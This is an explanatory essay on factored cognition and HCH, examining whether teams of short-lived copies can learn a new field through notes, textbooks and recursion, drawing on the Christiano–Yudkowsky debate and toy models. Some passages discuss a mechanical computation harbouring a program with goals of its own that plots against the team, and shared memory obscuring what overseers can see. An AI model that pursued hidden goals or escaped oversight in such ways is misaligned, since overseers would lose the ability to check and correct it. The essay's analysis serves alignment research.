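# Can many short-lived thinkers learn a new field? Notes, textbooks and practice in factored cognition

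## What is being asked, and where the question comes from

Factored cognition is the idea of solving a hard problem by splitting it into small tasks, each of which someone can do without knowing the whole. The name comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation. The idea belongs to a family of proposals for safe AI in which a very capable reasoner consists of many copies of one person, or of a model that imitates that person. Each copy thinks for minutes or hours and then stops. One such stretch of thinking is an episode. A copy starts an episode with no memory of earlier ones except what someone has written down for it.

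Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea by asking what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like. Someone with a computer, fifteen minutes and no knowledge of physics will make little progress on this question. Suppose that person can now assign up to a hundred tasks to equally able copies, who also have only fifteen minutes each by their own clocks but work so fast that their answers come back at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. Amplification in general means making a more capable system by letting a weaker thinker call on many copies of itself. The step can be repeated, so that each of the hundred copies has a hundred assistants too.

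One step gives 101 thinkers and about 25 hours of thought, two steps give 10,101 thinkers and some 2,500 hours, and three steps give more than 250,000 hours, or about three whole careers. That should be plenty of time to learn some physics, but no member of the team has spent more than fifteen minutes on it, and whatever they understand is lost at the end of the episode unless they write it down. The question is whether such a team can become competent in a field that none of its members knew at the start, where competence means the ability to solve new problems in the field rather than having its facts at hand.

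### Why anyone would want short-lived thinkers

The main reason to build a thinker in this seemingly perverse way is that a model needs a great many samples of human thinking to learn to imitate it, and short samples are easier to collect in large numbers. At 2,000 working hours a year, ten years of one person's work can yield 120,000 ten-minute samples or a single ten-year one. In an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky reports this constraint from conversations with Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose work on amplification lies behind most of these proposals. By Yudkowsky's account, the simulated people could live for only a day because nobody could collect enough labelled cases of people thinking for a month.

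Another hope is that the system will have good motives. A system that learns to maximise someone's approval may find ways of getting approval that the person would hate. An exact imitation of a well-meaning person would have that person's intentions as well as their skills. Yudkowsky, otherwise a severe critic of the plan, singles this out as its most interesting idea. Christiano replied that this would be true of an exact imitation, but he thought one implausible and meant to rely on other safeguards, including a smarter overseer that examines how the weaker system reasons. Yudkowsky also objected that a system made of well-meaning parts may not itself be well-meaning if no part understands what the whole is doing. The safety case therefore depends on the question about competence, because people can apply their good intentions only to matters they understand.

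Short tasks are easier to supervise, too. Ought's 2022 tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, contrasts systems in which people check the reasoning steps with systems in which they check only the result. It treats factoring as a precondition for checking the steps.

A model trained to imitate what a person does in ten minutes can, at best, do what that person can do in ten minutes. Amplification is meant to let it do more. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned amplification into a training method for tasks that no single human can perform or judge, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A human expert H receives a question, asks a series of subquestions, gets an answer to each from a copy of the current model X, and composes a final answer. X then learns to predict the answers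 produced by H working with several copies of X. At first X answers at random and H does all the work. Soon X learns to answer the simplest questions, and with its help H can answer slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H, without anyone having to assemble that team.

The method worked on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. Learning to split the problems up took tens of thousands of examples, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions. But a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a human, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

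X learns to predict the team's output, so if H and the helpers cannot make progress on the physics question, there is no good answer for X to learn. Training therefore doesn't remove the difficulty, even though X's weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training changes) can hold far more than anyone takes in during an episode.

### HCH, and its machinery on one small task

Christiano calls the limiting case HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would, given the same machine. The definition refers to itself, so expanding it gives an endless tree, with a person at the top, copies who answer that person's questions, and further copies who answer theirs. Each short-lived thinker in the tree is called a node. Nobody can build HCH, but it is useful as a fixed thing to argue about because it shows what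 amplification could do if there were no limit on the number of copies.

HCH comes in two forms. In weak HCH, a node sends a question to a copy, which returns a finished answer and then ends. In strong HCH, a node can ask the same copy follow-up questions and can pass on pointers to other copies, so that the recipient can consult a copy that already knows the subject.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* breaks amplification into parts that can be counted and budgeted. Its basic unit is H, here a worker with fifteen minutes, and it writes f(x, n) for a procedure that takes a task x and calls on H at most n times. One of its examples is multiplying 351 by 5019. If we pretend that each worker can do only one easy step, this problem is enough to illustrate every part.

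Iteration is the simplest way to use more than one worker. For three calls it looks like this:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

It reads from the inside out. The first worker sees the task, the number of calls remaining (two) and an empty starting text. She works out 300 × 5019 and writes, "300 done, total so far 1,505,700; 50 and 1 still to do." The second worker sees the task and that note, adds 50 × 5019 and writes down a new total of 1,756,650. The third adds the last 5,019 and returns 1,761,669. A chain is a sequence like this, in which each thinker continues from the previous one's notes. Ought's one condition is that the notes must be short enough to write and read in the time available, which is easy for a sum but might be the whole difficulty for a field of physics. Ought has also tried chains with people, in a programming experiment called Relay.

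Recursion replaces the chain with a tree. The worker at the top asks three subquestions, 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, and adds up the answers. The worker who gets 300 × 5019 can ask someone else for 3 × 5019 and put two zeros on the end. To keep the tree finite, each worker receives a budget of calls, assigns part of it to each subquestion, and gets back any calls the helpers did not use. When n is unlimited, this scheme is called HCH.

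In the thought experiment, answers come back instantly, but real helpers take time. Of the ways Ought considers to handle this delay, it prefers giving the rest of the job to a different worker after every subquestion. Anything the first worker didn't write down is lost. With real people, then, even a single node is handled by a series of workers who share only their notes.

Pointers let workers use material that is too big to read. If the second number had a million digits instead of four, no worker could read the whole question. But a worker can ask "What is 300 times #1?", where #1 stands for the number, and the next worker can pass #1 along unopened or open it and look at a part. A book can be represented the same way, as a few sentences followed by a pointer to the rest.

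In strong HCH the worker at the top can also put follow-up questions to a copy who has already answered. If she doubts the figure of 250,950 that came back for 50 × 5019, she can ask the copy who produced it how he got there, whereas in weak HCH she can only put the question to a fresh copy, who starts again. This seems well suited to learning, since a copy who has spent time on a topic remains available. But nobody can freeze a human being and resume him later, so in practice Ought would give the follow-up to a new worker along with a record of what the old one did, and the new worker would again be relying on notes. (A language model can continue from a transcript, but only if the transcript fits into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time.) And if the follow-ups can go on indefinitely, the copy is no longer short-lived, and the shortage of long training examples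 is a problem again.

With pointers and either recursion or iteration, the scheme can in principle run any computer program, because each worker can carry out one step of a simple computing machine and pass the rest along. So if a tree of short-lived thinkers fails at physics, the tree's structure is not the cause. The workers still have to find the program, though, and each has only fifteen minutes. They could also answer the physics question by blindly executing an AI program that a wiser party wrote for them, but we would learn nothing from that about what short-lived thinkers can work out for themselves. Yudkowsky asked Christiano how people who know only arithmetic at the start of their single day could ever invent an advanced method from calculus, and his challenge rules out relying on a program supplied by someone wiser.

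Working versions of recursion and pointers now exist. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) appears to formalize the same recursive rule, in which a parent computation pauses while a child solves the subproblem, then continues with the child's answer added to its text.

The child in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also sees only its own piece of the work and returns only an answer, as in weak HCH.

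Pointers are the main idea of *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025). The system keeps a long text outside the model, as a named object in a programming environment. The model sees the text's length and a short opening passage, then writes code that cuts the text up and calls further models on the pieces. One test asks questions whose answers depend on nearly every pair of entries in a list. OpenAI's GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. With one level of calls to a smaller model it scored 58, and with three levels 76, at roughly twice the cost per question. On another test, with a thousand documents that far exceeded GPT-5's context window, the recursive system got 91% right, while an agent that read the documents and kept a running summary got about 70%. A weaker model wrote the summaries, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of recursion. More levels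 did not always help. On questions about computer code, the score fell from 66 with two levels to 58 with three.

These are good results for accessing information. But the question here is about mastering ideas that are new to the model, and the tests did not require that.

### What would count as learning a field

"Learning a field" can mean at least three things, and a team of short-lived thinkers might manage one without the others. In calculus, the first is storing facts, such as the rule for differentiating a product, so that they can be produced on request. Pointers and a decent index are nearly enough for that. The second is solving standard problems, such as choosing a substitution that works for an integral one has never seen, which is what competence means here. The third is extending the field by coming up with a method that no book contains, and perhaps first noticing that one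 is missing. Owning every calculus textbook isn't enough to pass the exam, and many people who pass it never add a theorem.

It also matters whether the claim is about what a team could do with unlimited copies or with a number that someone could actually run. With unlimited copies, a team could do a great deal by brute force. Workers who can check a proof line by line could write out every string of 200 characters from an alphabet of 50 symbols and test each one. They would find any proof of that length, but there are about 10^340 such strings. Ought hopes for a guarantee that some finite amount of computation will reach any achievable quality of answer, and that guarantee would allow a search this large.

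Supporters of amplification reply that they never intend to run the enormous tree, only to train a model that approximates its answers. This shifts the difficulty to training, where the model must learn from a feasible number of examples to predict the answers of a tree too large to run. The successes of 2018 were on toy problems. A system that makes its calls explicitly, as recursive language models do, has to run every one.

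The question also depends on what the team starts with. It may have a textbook, whose writers have already decided which ideas matter, named them and put them in a workable order. Or it may have only raw data and problems, and must do all of that itself. Success with a textbook would show that short-lived thinkers can use a field, but not whether they could have built one. In both cases, every node starts with the language, arithmetic and general education of the person it copies.

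A human student turns experience into lasting changes in the brain. A team of short-lived thinkers can replace those changes only with writing. That writing could include notes, textbooks and curricula, which serve different purposes.

Notes are written in one episode to be read in later ones. They have to record the state of a particular piece of work: what has worked, what has failed and why, and what to try next. They are useful only if reading them takes less time than redoing the work, and they must make sense to a reader who shares none of the writer's half-formed impressions.

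A textbook has to explain what many problems in the field have in common, so that it helps with problems its writer never saw. For a reader with fifteen minutes, it must be either very short or very easy to search. Searching is hard for beginners because an index lists ideas by name, and they often don't know the name of the idea that would help.

A curriculum orders material and exercises so that each step needs only the steps before it. It works for an ordinary student because, by the fiftieth exercise, he has learned from the first forty-nine. In a tree of fresh copies, the copy that gets the fiftieth exercise has done none of the others. A curriculum would therefore have to be short enough for one copy to complete within a single episode, or its effect would have to survive as text, perhaps as worked examples that a new copy can compare with its own problem. Otherwise someone has to train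 the model's weights on the exercises, and then the copies are no longer relying on text alone.

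## The dispute over whether written knowledge can replace a trained mind

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something that a system of short-lived copies could never do. Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) describes a person who knows only concrete arithmetic, is bright enough to get to algebra by the end of a day, and stops when the day is over. Yudkowsky asks how any number of copies of that person could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses both the slope of the error and how that slope changes, without writing out the huge table of second derivatives (the Hessian) that describes those changes. He chose this method, though it was already out of date, because he knew of no everyday comparison that would let someone without a real grasp of calculus use it in a design. By contrast, acceleration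 gives anyone a fair idea of an ordinary second derivative.

The copies are not allowed to succeed by running a program they don't understand. Someone could train an immortal dog to operate a Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation, and the machine might then do advanced mathematics that the dog didn't understand. That would defeat the purpose, because the dog couldn't tell whether the mathematics served a good or bad end.

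The example is hard because a copy that starts from arithmetic needs the whole day to get through algebra, which calculus requires, and has no time left for calculus. Notes can help only if they let a copy learn algebra faster or do useful work on calculus without knowing algebra. In his replies, Christiano mostly argues that people can do useful work on a subject that none of them understands as a whole.

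In a brief first reply, he said he expected that even people with very little time each would eventually converge on good enough answers. He proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky disagreed, then running the experiment. In the comments, he added that he saw a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break up a task like inventing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces, in a way that looked "fair" and did not reduce them to human transistors. If so, he expected good demonstrations within a year or two. For hard tasks, he had in mind a partial demonstration, in which ordinary people answer some of the subquestions directly and a sceptic can demand that any of those answers be worked out in full.

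Two years later a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. Christiano said they had not and that progress was much slower than he had hoped, even on physics problems he considered easier than Yudkowsky's example. He attributed this mostly to people, institutions and the difficulty of getting things done. The delay is weak evidence that such demonstrations are impossible, but it left both sides with little to go on besides argument.

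### Holding a theory in parts

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post could not see how to split up a problem that would take a scientist of John von Neumann's calibre a year. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, would fail to match one scientist working for a year. The commenter conceded that they would probably succeed, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could. Although they would have about 1.7 million hours between them, each would have to learn everything discovered so far before adding to it, like an alchemist trying to absorb his predecessors' work before he died.

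Christiano denied that anyone needs to hold the whole theory in their head. Under a theory, reality might be the only thing that satisfies both condition A and condition B, and one person can work on A while another works on B.

A team can test a theory from calculus and make predictions from it without any worker understanding exponential growth. Suppose the theory is that some quantity (A) always grows at a rate equal to its present size and (B) starts at 1. Someone proposes that the quantity doubles with every unit of time. The worker responsible for B accepts this, since such a quantity can start at 1. The worker responsible for A rejects it, because a quantity that doubles in each unit of time grows at only about 0.69 times its size. Neither needs to know what the other is checking. The team can also predict the quantity's size after one unit of time. The first of ten workers takes the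 starting value, 1, adds a tenth of it and passes on 1.1. The next adds a tenth of that, and so on, until the last writes down 2.59. A hundred workers who each add a hundredth get 2.70, and the exact answer is the number e, about 2.718.

So Christiano had reason to ask his critic to name a specific thing that a person can do with knowledge in their head but a group cannot do with the same knowledge spread among its members. In the example, though, someone had already chosen A and B as the two conditions worth writing down, and someone had thought of moving forward in small steps.

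### What formal rules cover in calculus

Yudkowsky had earlier used calculus as an example of understanding that would not spread across many people. Christiano replied that anything people can formalise can be spread in this way, because they can pass formal statements around quite easily. In his view, intuition lets people quickly reach conclusions that they would reach slowly by formal reasoning, and amplification works well in exactly this situation.

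Differentiation is a case where he is right. To differentiate x² sin x, a worker who knows the product rule asks one helper for the derivative of x² and another for the derivative of sin x. They return 2x and cos x, and the worker writes 2x sin x + x² cos x. The helpers don't need to know what their answers are for, and the worker always knows what to do next.

Integration is different because the rule for integration by parts, ∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du, doesn't specify which part of the problem to call u. For ∫ x cos x dx, choosing u = x gives x sin x − ∫ sin x dx, which takes one more step to solve. Choosing u = cos x is also valid but leads to ∫ ½x² sin x dx, which is harder than the original. A student who has done fifty of these sees at once which choice to make. Textbooks pass on some of this skill, for instance by advising students to let u be the factor that gets simpler when differentiated.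 In the late 1960s the mathematician Robert Risch worked out a systematic procedure for a wide class of integrals, which either finds the answer or shows that no formula of the usual kind exists. That supports Christiano, because it turned a knack into rules. But it took nearly three hundred years, and the people who wrote the rules were already very skilled at integration.

A team without a feel for a subject can try every option instead. Christiano says that such a brute-force search, perhaps over guesses sampled from people, can substitute for a flash of insight. The number of workers needed depends on how well the guesses are chosen. Three steps of Ought's amplification give about a million workers. If every stage of a problem offers ten options, a million workers can try every combination across six stages. If a feel for the subject narrows each choice to two options, they can cover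 nearly twenty stages. Each further step of amplification multiplies the workforce by a hundred, which adds only two stages when each has ten options.

It is also hard to write down in advance how to notice that something is wrong. Suppose a team is asked for the area under 1/x² between −1 and 1. One worker correctly finds that the integral of 1/x² is −1/x, and another correctly puts in the two end points and gets −2. But 1/x² is positive everywhere, so the area can't be negative. The rule doesn't apply here because the function goes to infinity at zero. Anyone picturing the curve would see that the minus sign is wrong. A team can add written instructions to check the sign and to look for places where the function goes to infinity, and a good textbook has both, but such instructions cover only the kinds of oddity that someone has already noticed.

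Hessian-free optimization shows the same division. Near the present weights, the change in error from a small step d is roughly g·d + ½ d·Hd, where g is the slope and H the Hessian. The best step solves Hd = −g. With a million weights, H has a trillion entries, far too many to work with. But a standard method solves such equations using only the product Hv for one direction v at a time, never H itself. That product is approximately the change in slope over a short distance along v, divided by that distance, so each product takes only two slope calculations. Once this is written down, people can check it line by line and carry it out with little more than arithmetic. Yudkowsky asked how they would come to suspect that they could do without H.

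The formalisation argument is therefore strong for a field that somebody has already formalised. Mathematicians used calculus for more than a century before anyone made it rigorous. In that time they relied on judgment about which steps to trust, and a team without a textbook would need the same judgment.

### Why the team is allowed to be slow

A commenter objected that falling back on brute force sacrificed speed. Christiano replied, as supporters of amplification generally do, that the team exists only to train a model. Suppose a team tries every substitution on thousands of integrals, and the model learns which substitutions tend to work. The next team has copies of that model as helpers, so it no longer has to try them all.

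This is a good reply to the complaint about cost, as long as the helpers from each round can handle the next one. It also changes the dispute, because a model whose weights change with practice is itself a trained mind. Written knowledge then has to be good enough to train that model.

The team would also need a way to tell whether its answers were getting better. Christiano had offered the Go program AlphaGo as a model of amplification. In AlphaGo, a search looks ahead from a position, a network learns to predict the search's result, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. Yudkowsky replied that this works because the rules of Go determine who has won. He imagined a network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs, and a second network that learns to reach the first one's later opinions immediately. Without an external check on which opinions are right, repeating this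 process gets only as far as the first network would have got by itself. Christiano agreed that amplification can't beat letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't consider this a serious limit because he thought people would reach good enough answers. However, a person who thinks for years also gets years of practice that the copies lack.

Vaniver (2019), another contributor to the online discussion of Christiano's plan, argues that finding out how many golf balls fit into a Boeing 737 is much easier than finding out which way of thinking gives the best estimates of such things. People who judge a new way of thinking by their old one may simply approve what they already do. Integrals are unusually easy to check, because anyone can differentiate the result, but there is no similarly quick way to check whether a new definition will prove fruitful.

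### Skills that work only on familiar inputs

Wei Dai raised a different objection, that a person who has learned a task may store a good method for it in their brain's connections but be able to use it only on the kind of input they learned from. A radiologist can spot a tumour in an X-ray at a glance, but she can't use that skill if she is given the brightness of one dot at a time. (Christiano thought highly of Dai's criticism. In *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for objections to the scheme, he awarded $5,000 for a post by Dai and the surrounding discussion, which concerned the difficulty of learning to accept correction when the learning is done in small pieces.)

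In some versions of the scheme Christiano had in mind, each person sees less than 100 bits of input, about as much as twenty random letters, because small messages give an attacker less room to mislead the reader. Most human expertise would be out of reach in those versions. Christiano called Dai's point a tight impossibility argument and did not try to get round it. He noted that in science, a researcher might need to hold an entire hypothesis in mind to use what they have learned.

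He accepted that the skill would be lost. The team would have to learn the task again from scratch, and would need data from the world wherever the skill depended on facts about the world. This didn't trouble him because he never expected amplification to supply such facts. He wanted a system that could respond well to whatever data it received. His concern was whether a person who had never trained for the task would still be "universal", meaning that a large enough tree of such people could reach any level of sophistication.

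Christiano concedes nothing in his reply if nobody on the team knew the field to begin with, because there is no old skill to lose. But the team still has to learn the field. Suppose it has 100,000 X-rays, each with a diagnosis attached. People could propose written rules, such as "look for a pale patch with a ragged edge", test each rule on the images and keep the ones that predict well. When the rules give a wrong diagnosis, someone has to work out which ones to change. In a brain or a neural network, each mistake slightly adjusts a great many connections, so nobody has to work out which one was at fault. Vaniver raises the same difficulty about training the question-answering system, because whoever corrects it must either understand how its way of thinking led to its answers or use a tremendous amount of computation searching blindly. Christiano shows that relearning is the right thing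 to ask about, but he doesn't show that people can do it in writing.

### Why being able to run any program is not enough

A tree with pointers can carry out any computation, and some computations learn. This suggests, but may not prove, that a big enough tree of people can learn whatever a computer can.

But the same is true of the immortal dog, and of a tree of people who can only compare two symbols and write down a third. If that were enough to answer Yudkowsky, the workers' education and good sense would make no difference to what the team could learn. The workers would still have to find a suitable program, and they might have no idea what it was doing.

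If the team does find one, it might simulate a neural network, with one person for each neuron, and adjust the numbers until the output fits the data. The team would then have a trained skill, stored as figures on slips of paper that no one could understand. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared the people in such a tree to ants and the program to a complicated ant colony, and added that well-meaning people who did not know how to make such a program safe would refuse to run it.

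Christiano worried that a team might adopt a theory only because a mass of mechanical calculation kept predicting well, and that the calculation might contain a program with goals of its own. He argued that any plotting against the team would have to happen somewhere in the calculation, so the team could catch it if they could understand the program's thoughts by splitting them up. This defence also relies on factored cognition, but he thought it would be easier than the original task because the team would need only the kinds of search that the hidden program was already carrying out.

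There are many cases between a worker who understands nothing and a lone genius who understands everything. Suppose a proof of ten thousand lines is split into lemmas, and for each lemma some worker can say why the next one needs it. Nobody has the whole proof in mind, but the workers aren't working blindly. For Christiano's defence, it is enough that the team can work out what a given part is doing when someone asks, while Yudkowsky wanted somebody to have a full view of which actions have which consequences.

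### Research that will not fit into a message

Even people who understand their own part may have too much to tell each other. A commenter argued that many searches have a "wide" state, which includes the present position, the places already visited and earlier judgments about where to look. Sometimes this state can be compressed. The simplex algorithm, a standard way of finding the best plan under a set of limits, keeps everything it needs in one table of numbers, so one worker can do a step and hand the table to the next. The commenter suspected that the creative problems in science and engineering can't be compressed this way. A scientist with only a week to work might spend all of it learning what others had done, and the next scientist might do the same.

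The tree structure makes this worse because workers on separate branches cannot share their findings directly. In a game such as Go, different workers can examine different moves and report upwards, which works if the moves are unrelated. But a discovery about one line of play often changes what is worth trying in another. Vaniver gives the example of designing a car, where the designer sketches each part separately, then revises it on learning what the other parts require.

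Christiano replied that a worker who needs to know what happened in another branch can have that whole branch run again as a subquestion. This is correct, so sideways links add nothing to what a tree can do in principle, but they greatly reduce the work. Suppose a car has ten parts, and revising any part requires looking at the latest draft of all ten. If the drafts are saved, three rounds take 30 pieces of work and ten rounds take 100. If every worker has to have the earlier drafts made again, three rounds take 1,110 pieces and ten rounds take about eleven billion. Christiano again relied on the trained model, which could supply the drafts immediately.

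Shared files would be the obvious remedy. Vaniver thinks that most human reasoning needs something like them, but that they make the scheme less safe. In the plain scheme, every message answers a question and is in readable English that an overseer can see. Once any worker can write to a common memory that any other can read, it is harder to be sure what influenced an answer. Length is also a problem, because if no answer may exceed a page, the team can produce a 300-page report only by combining pages that no single worker has read as a whole.

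Christiano proposed spreading the state itself over a large number of people, and admitted that whether this would work was an open question. He asked for an example from modern science of an understanding that many short-lived people could not collectively hold and use. The critics had described what such an example would be like, but the two sides did not agree on one in the discussion. Vaniver, who shares the intuition that big thoughts need big contexts, thinks experiments should decide the question.

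### Ramanujan's intuitions

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is perhaps the best candidate for a mind that writing can't replace. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) retells a story in which he solved a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n. For one house, number x, the house numbers on one side have the same sum as those on the other. The task is to find x and n, given that the street has at least 50 houses and at most 500. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then it came to him.

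Short-lived workers could easily solve the puzzle itself. The condition reduces to x² = n(n + 1)/2, so they could test the 450 or so possible values of n and find 288 houses, with x = 204. With some algebra they could show that the solutions correspond to certain fractions close to the square root of 2: 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on, where the top is 2n + 1 and the bottom is 2x. All of this splits well into small tasks. But Zhu doubted that spelling out reasoning in words could reproduce the intuition that picked continued fractions in the first place.

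Zhu accepted that written knowledge is enough for checking results. Ramanujan left nearly 3,900, and later mathematicians have proved almost all of them. But as far as Zhu knew, nobody since had reasoned in Ramanujan's style, although his notebooks have been open to study for decades. This is some evidence that the style cannot be learned from writing. It is weaker evidence that competence cannot be, because the mathematicians who proved his results and went on to find new ones did so in their own styles.

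Christiano's scheme requires more than competence, however. Zhu's question concerned a requirement called ascription universality, which is roughly that the overseers should together know everything the AI knows. If an AI proved theorems the way Ramanujan did, confirming each theorem afterwards would not be enough. The team could reasonably trust the AI's intuition on more theorems of the same sort because it had been right so often. But that record would not justify trusting it where no one can check, since a process that gave true answers only when they could be checked would have the same record.

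A commenter guessed that the team would have to take the theorem-prover apart, find out why it works and then reason the same way. The commenter thought this was possible but might take too much work. The work might grow faster than the size of the program, or even faster than any fixed power of that size, because the team might first have to invent new theory, such as a good account of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Another commenter suggested a less demanding rule for one use of the scheme, under which the team would reject any computation it couldn't understand within a fixed multiple of the computation's own length. A team that followed this rule might have to reject a theorem-prover that worked like Ramanujan, no matter how many of its theorems turned out to be true.

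## Models of how much of a short life goes on catching up

The commenter who compared short-lived scientists to alchemists was thinking of a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017). A king's messenger asks the alchemists' guild to help a dying prince. The guild refuses, because its members spend nearly their whole lives learning what earlier alchemists knew and can't spare a few minutes. The story contains enough arithmetic to model the worry that each copy will use up its time learning what others have already found out.

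### A limit set by reading speed

Alexander does the sum for an imaginary science in which everyone has 70 years to work and reads ten times as fast as earlier scholars made their discoveries. Nobody can discover anything before learning everything already known, and nobody can share out the learning. The first scholar does 70 years of research and writes it all down. The second reads the book in seven years, does 63 years of research and leaves a book worth 133. The third needs 13.3 years to read that one and leaves about 190 (Alexander makes it 200, a slip in the subtraction). In general, a scholar who inherits K years of research leaves

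K + (70 − K/10) = 0.9K + 70.

This total approaches 700 years but never exceeds it. The fiftieth scholar has about five months left for research, and the hundredth has less than a day. An editor who rewrites the books so people learn from them twice as fast raises the limit to 1,400 years, but editors also have to spend their lives learning what they edit.

The limit is the length of a life multiplied by how much faster people read than discover. If they read ten times faster, workers who live for 15 minutes can never get beyond two and a half hours' worth of discovery. The commenter thought 30 minutes would be far too short a life, but about a week might be enough if a scientist could absorb all earlier progress in a day or two and spend the rest adding to it.

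That guess depends much more on the quality of the text than on the week. If scientists learn ten times as fast as the discoverers worked, a 40-hour week limits them to 400 hours, or ten weeks, of earlier research, but the commenter had in mind decades or centuries of accumulated thought. To absorb even twenty years of it (40,000 working hours) in two eight-hour days, a scientist would have to learn 2,500 times as fast as the discoverers worked. This isn't absurd, since a first course in calculus takes a few hundred hours at most and covers ideas that occupied many mathematicians for more than a century. But teachers have been improving that course for three hundred years, and a team in a new field would have to edit its own text.

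Alexander's alchemist admits that architecture is not really like this. Besides the speeds of reading and discovery, he names how much a person must know before discovering anything and how far people can divide the subject among themselves. The 700-year limit comes from assuming the worst case for both of these. Factored cognition is a bet that people can usually divide a subject much further than the worst case allows.

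### Concepts needed at the same time

Even in a subject that divides well, some steps need several new ideas at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker lives for 60 minutes and needs 20 minutes to absorb each new concept. A step that needs two new concepts leaves 20 minutes for the work, and a step that needs three leaves none. With a better text that takes 10 minutes per concept, the worker could learn up to five concepts and still have 10 minutes for the work.

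The number of new concepts needed in a single step therefore matters more than the size of the field. A team can work through a field with a thousand concepts if every step needs at most two of them, because a different worker can take each step. But the team will get stuck in a field with only three concepts if the first interesting step needs all three.

One exercise in linear algebra is to prove that there is no linear operator T on seven-dimensional real space for which T² + T + I is nilpotent. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. I leaves every point where it is, and an operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times sends every point to zero. The proof needs one more concept, an eigenvector, which is a nonzero vector v that T multiplies by some number λ. T² + T + I then multiplies v by λ² + λ + 1. This equals (λ + ½)²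 + ¾, which is always positive, so applying T² + T + I repeatedly never sends v to zero.

A newcomer must learn three concepts to follow this (operator, nilpotent and eigenvector). Learning them takes his whole hour with the slower text but only half an hour with the better one. In the time left, he can give the line about (λ + ½)² to a helper who knows only school algebra.

The proof also assumes that T has an eigenvector, which follows from a theorem about real spaces with an odd number of dimensions. One common proof of that theorem uses two more concepts, determinants and characteristic polynomials. A worker who had to learn those as well would have 10 minutes left even with the better text. But he only has to know what the theorem states, and can leave the proof to somebody else. Most of mathematics saves effort this way, and practical skills may too. According to the review *Trade-offs,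 control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, techniques can improve from one group of participants to the next even when nobody understands why they work, as long as people copy the successful ones.

But borrowing a theorem helps only a worker who thinks to look for it. The exercise mentions seven dimensions, and the solver has to notice that seven matters only because it is odd. Someone who met eigenvectors ten minutes ago may well miss this. The figure of 10 or 20 minutes therefore has to mean the time needed to learn a concept well enough to use it, which could be much longer than it takes to read the definition.

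### Asking better questions as understanding grows

A short life also limits how often a thinker can change direction. One critic of HCH compared a node that has an hour with a person who thinks for a hundred years. Both split up problems, as anyone does who works out 12 × 17 by adding 10 × 17 and 2 × 17. But the person can switch between posing questions and working on them millions of times, and each answer affects what they ask next. The node has time for far fewer switches, although its helpers give it a fuller answer each time. The critic calls this the alternating problem.

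The critic's other objection, the translation problem, is that everything one node learns has to pass through text to reach another. If helpers spend 1,000 hours on a question, the person who asked it gets only their answer to read. A helper may discover something that matters more to the whole problem than the question he received, and leave it out because nobody asked. Halfway through her hour, the asker may want advice on what to ask next, but she first has to write down everything she has worked out so far. A skill that takes hundreds of examples to acquire won't fit into an answer. The follow-up questions and pointers in strong HCH help with the missing context but not much with the rest.

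The critic used a small model to show how much the alternating problem hinders thinkers. Each problem has a difficulty, and a thinker solves it when their progress, y, measured on the same scale, reaches that difficulty. This leaves open how much the answer to one question adds to y.

If each answer covered a fixed fraction of the difficulty, the same number of questions would be enough for any problem. That is hard to believe. To write 1/(a + bi) in the form c + di, you need little more than to ask how to make the denominator real. No obvious question gets you a tenth of the way to proving Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The critic found it more plausible that an answer adds a fixed fraction c of the progress already made, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. Each question then multiplies progress by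 1 + c, and a thinker who starts at 1 and asks t questions reaches

y = (1 + c)^t.

Suppose the node has time for 60 questions and c is 0.1. It reaches 1.1^60, or about 300. Now suppose the long-lived person asks a million questions but spends only a few seconds on each, so that each is worth a thousandth as much and c is 0.0001. That person reaches about 10^43 and overtakes the node after roughly 57,000 questions, or about four working weeks at ten seconds each.

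In this model, adding more layers of helpers does not make up for the limit on how many questions each node can ask. A node whose helpers answer perfectly can answer perfectly itself, but only until problems become so hard that 60 questions are not enough to build up the necessary understanding. A node could ask its helpers which questions to ask, but the critic expected this to be about as hard as solving the problem, since good questions depend on earlier answers. The critic concluded that HCH would not be superintelligent without brute force, and gave an 85% probability that Ought would fail at a related demonstration.

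The direction of this result is more believable than its size. If each question added a fixed 0.1 for the node and 0.0001 for the long-lived person, instead of a fixed percentage, they would finish at 7 and 101. The long-lived person would still understand more, but by a factor of 14 instead of forty powers of ten. The values of c are also invented, and 10^43 would be meaningless in any unit of understanding.

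### Chains that keep part of what they learn

Each node in the critic's comparison starts from nothing, but a chain can carry some progress forward. What follows is an original extension of the model, again with invented figures. Suppose that reading the notes takes half of each 60-minute life, so a thinker has time for 30 questions instead of 60. These multiply progress by 1.1^30, or about 17.4. Suppose also that the notes keep a share s of the progress the writer had made. From one episode to the next, progress then changes by a factor of

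s × 1.1^30 ≈ 17.4s.

The chain compounds when this is greater than 1, which means that s must be above about 6%.

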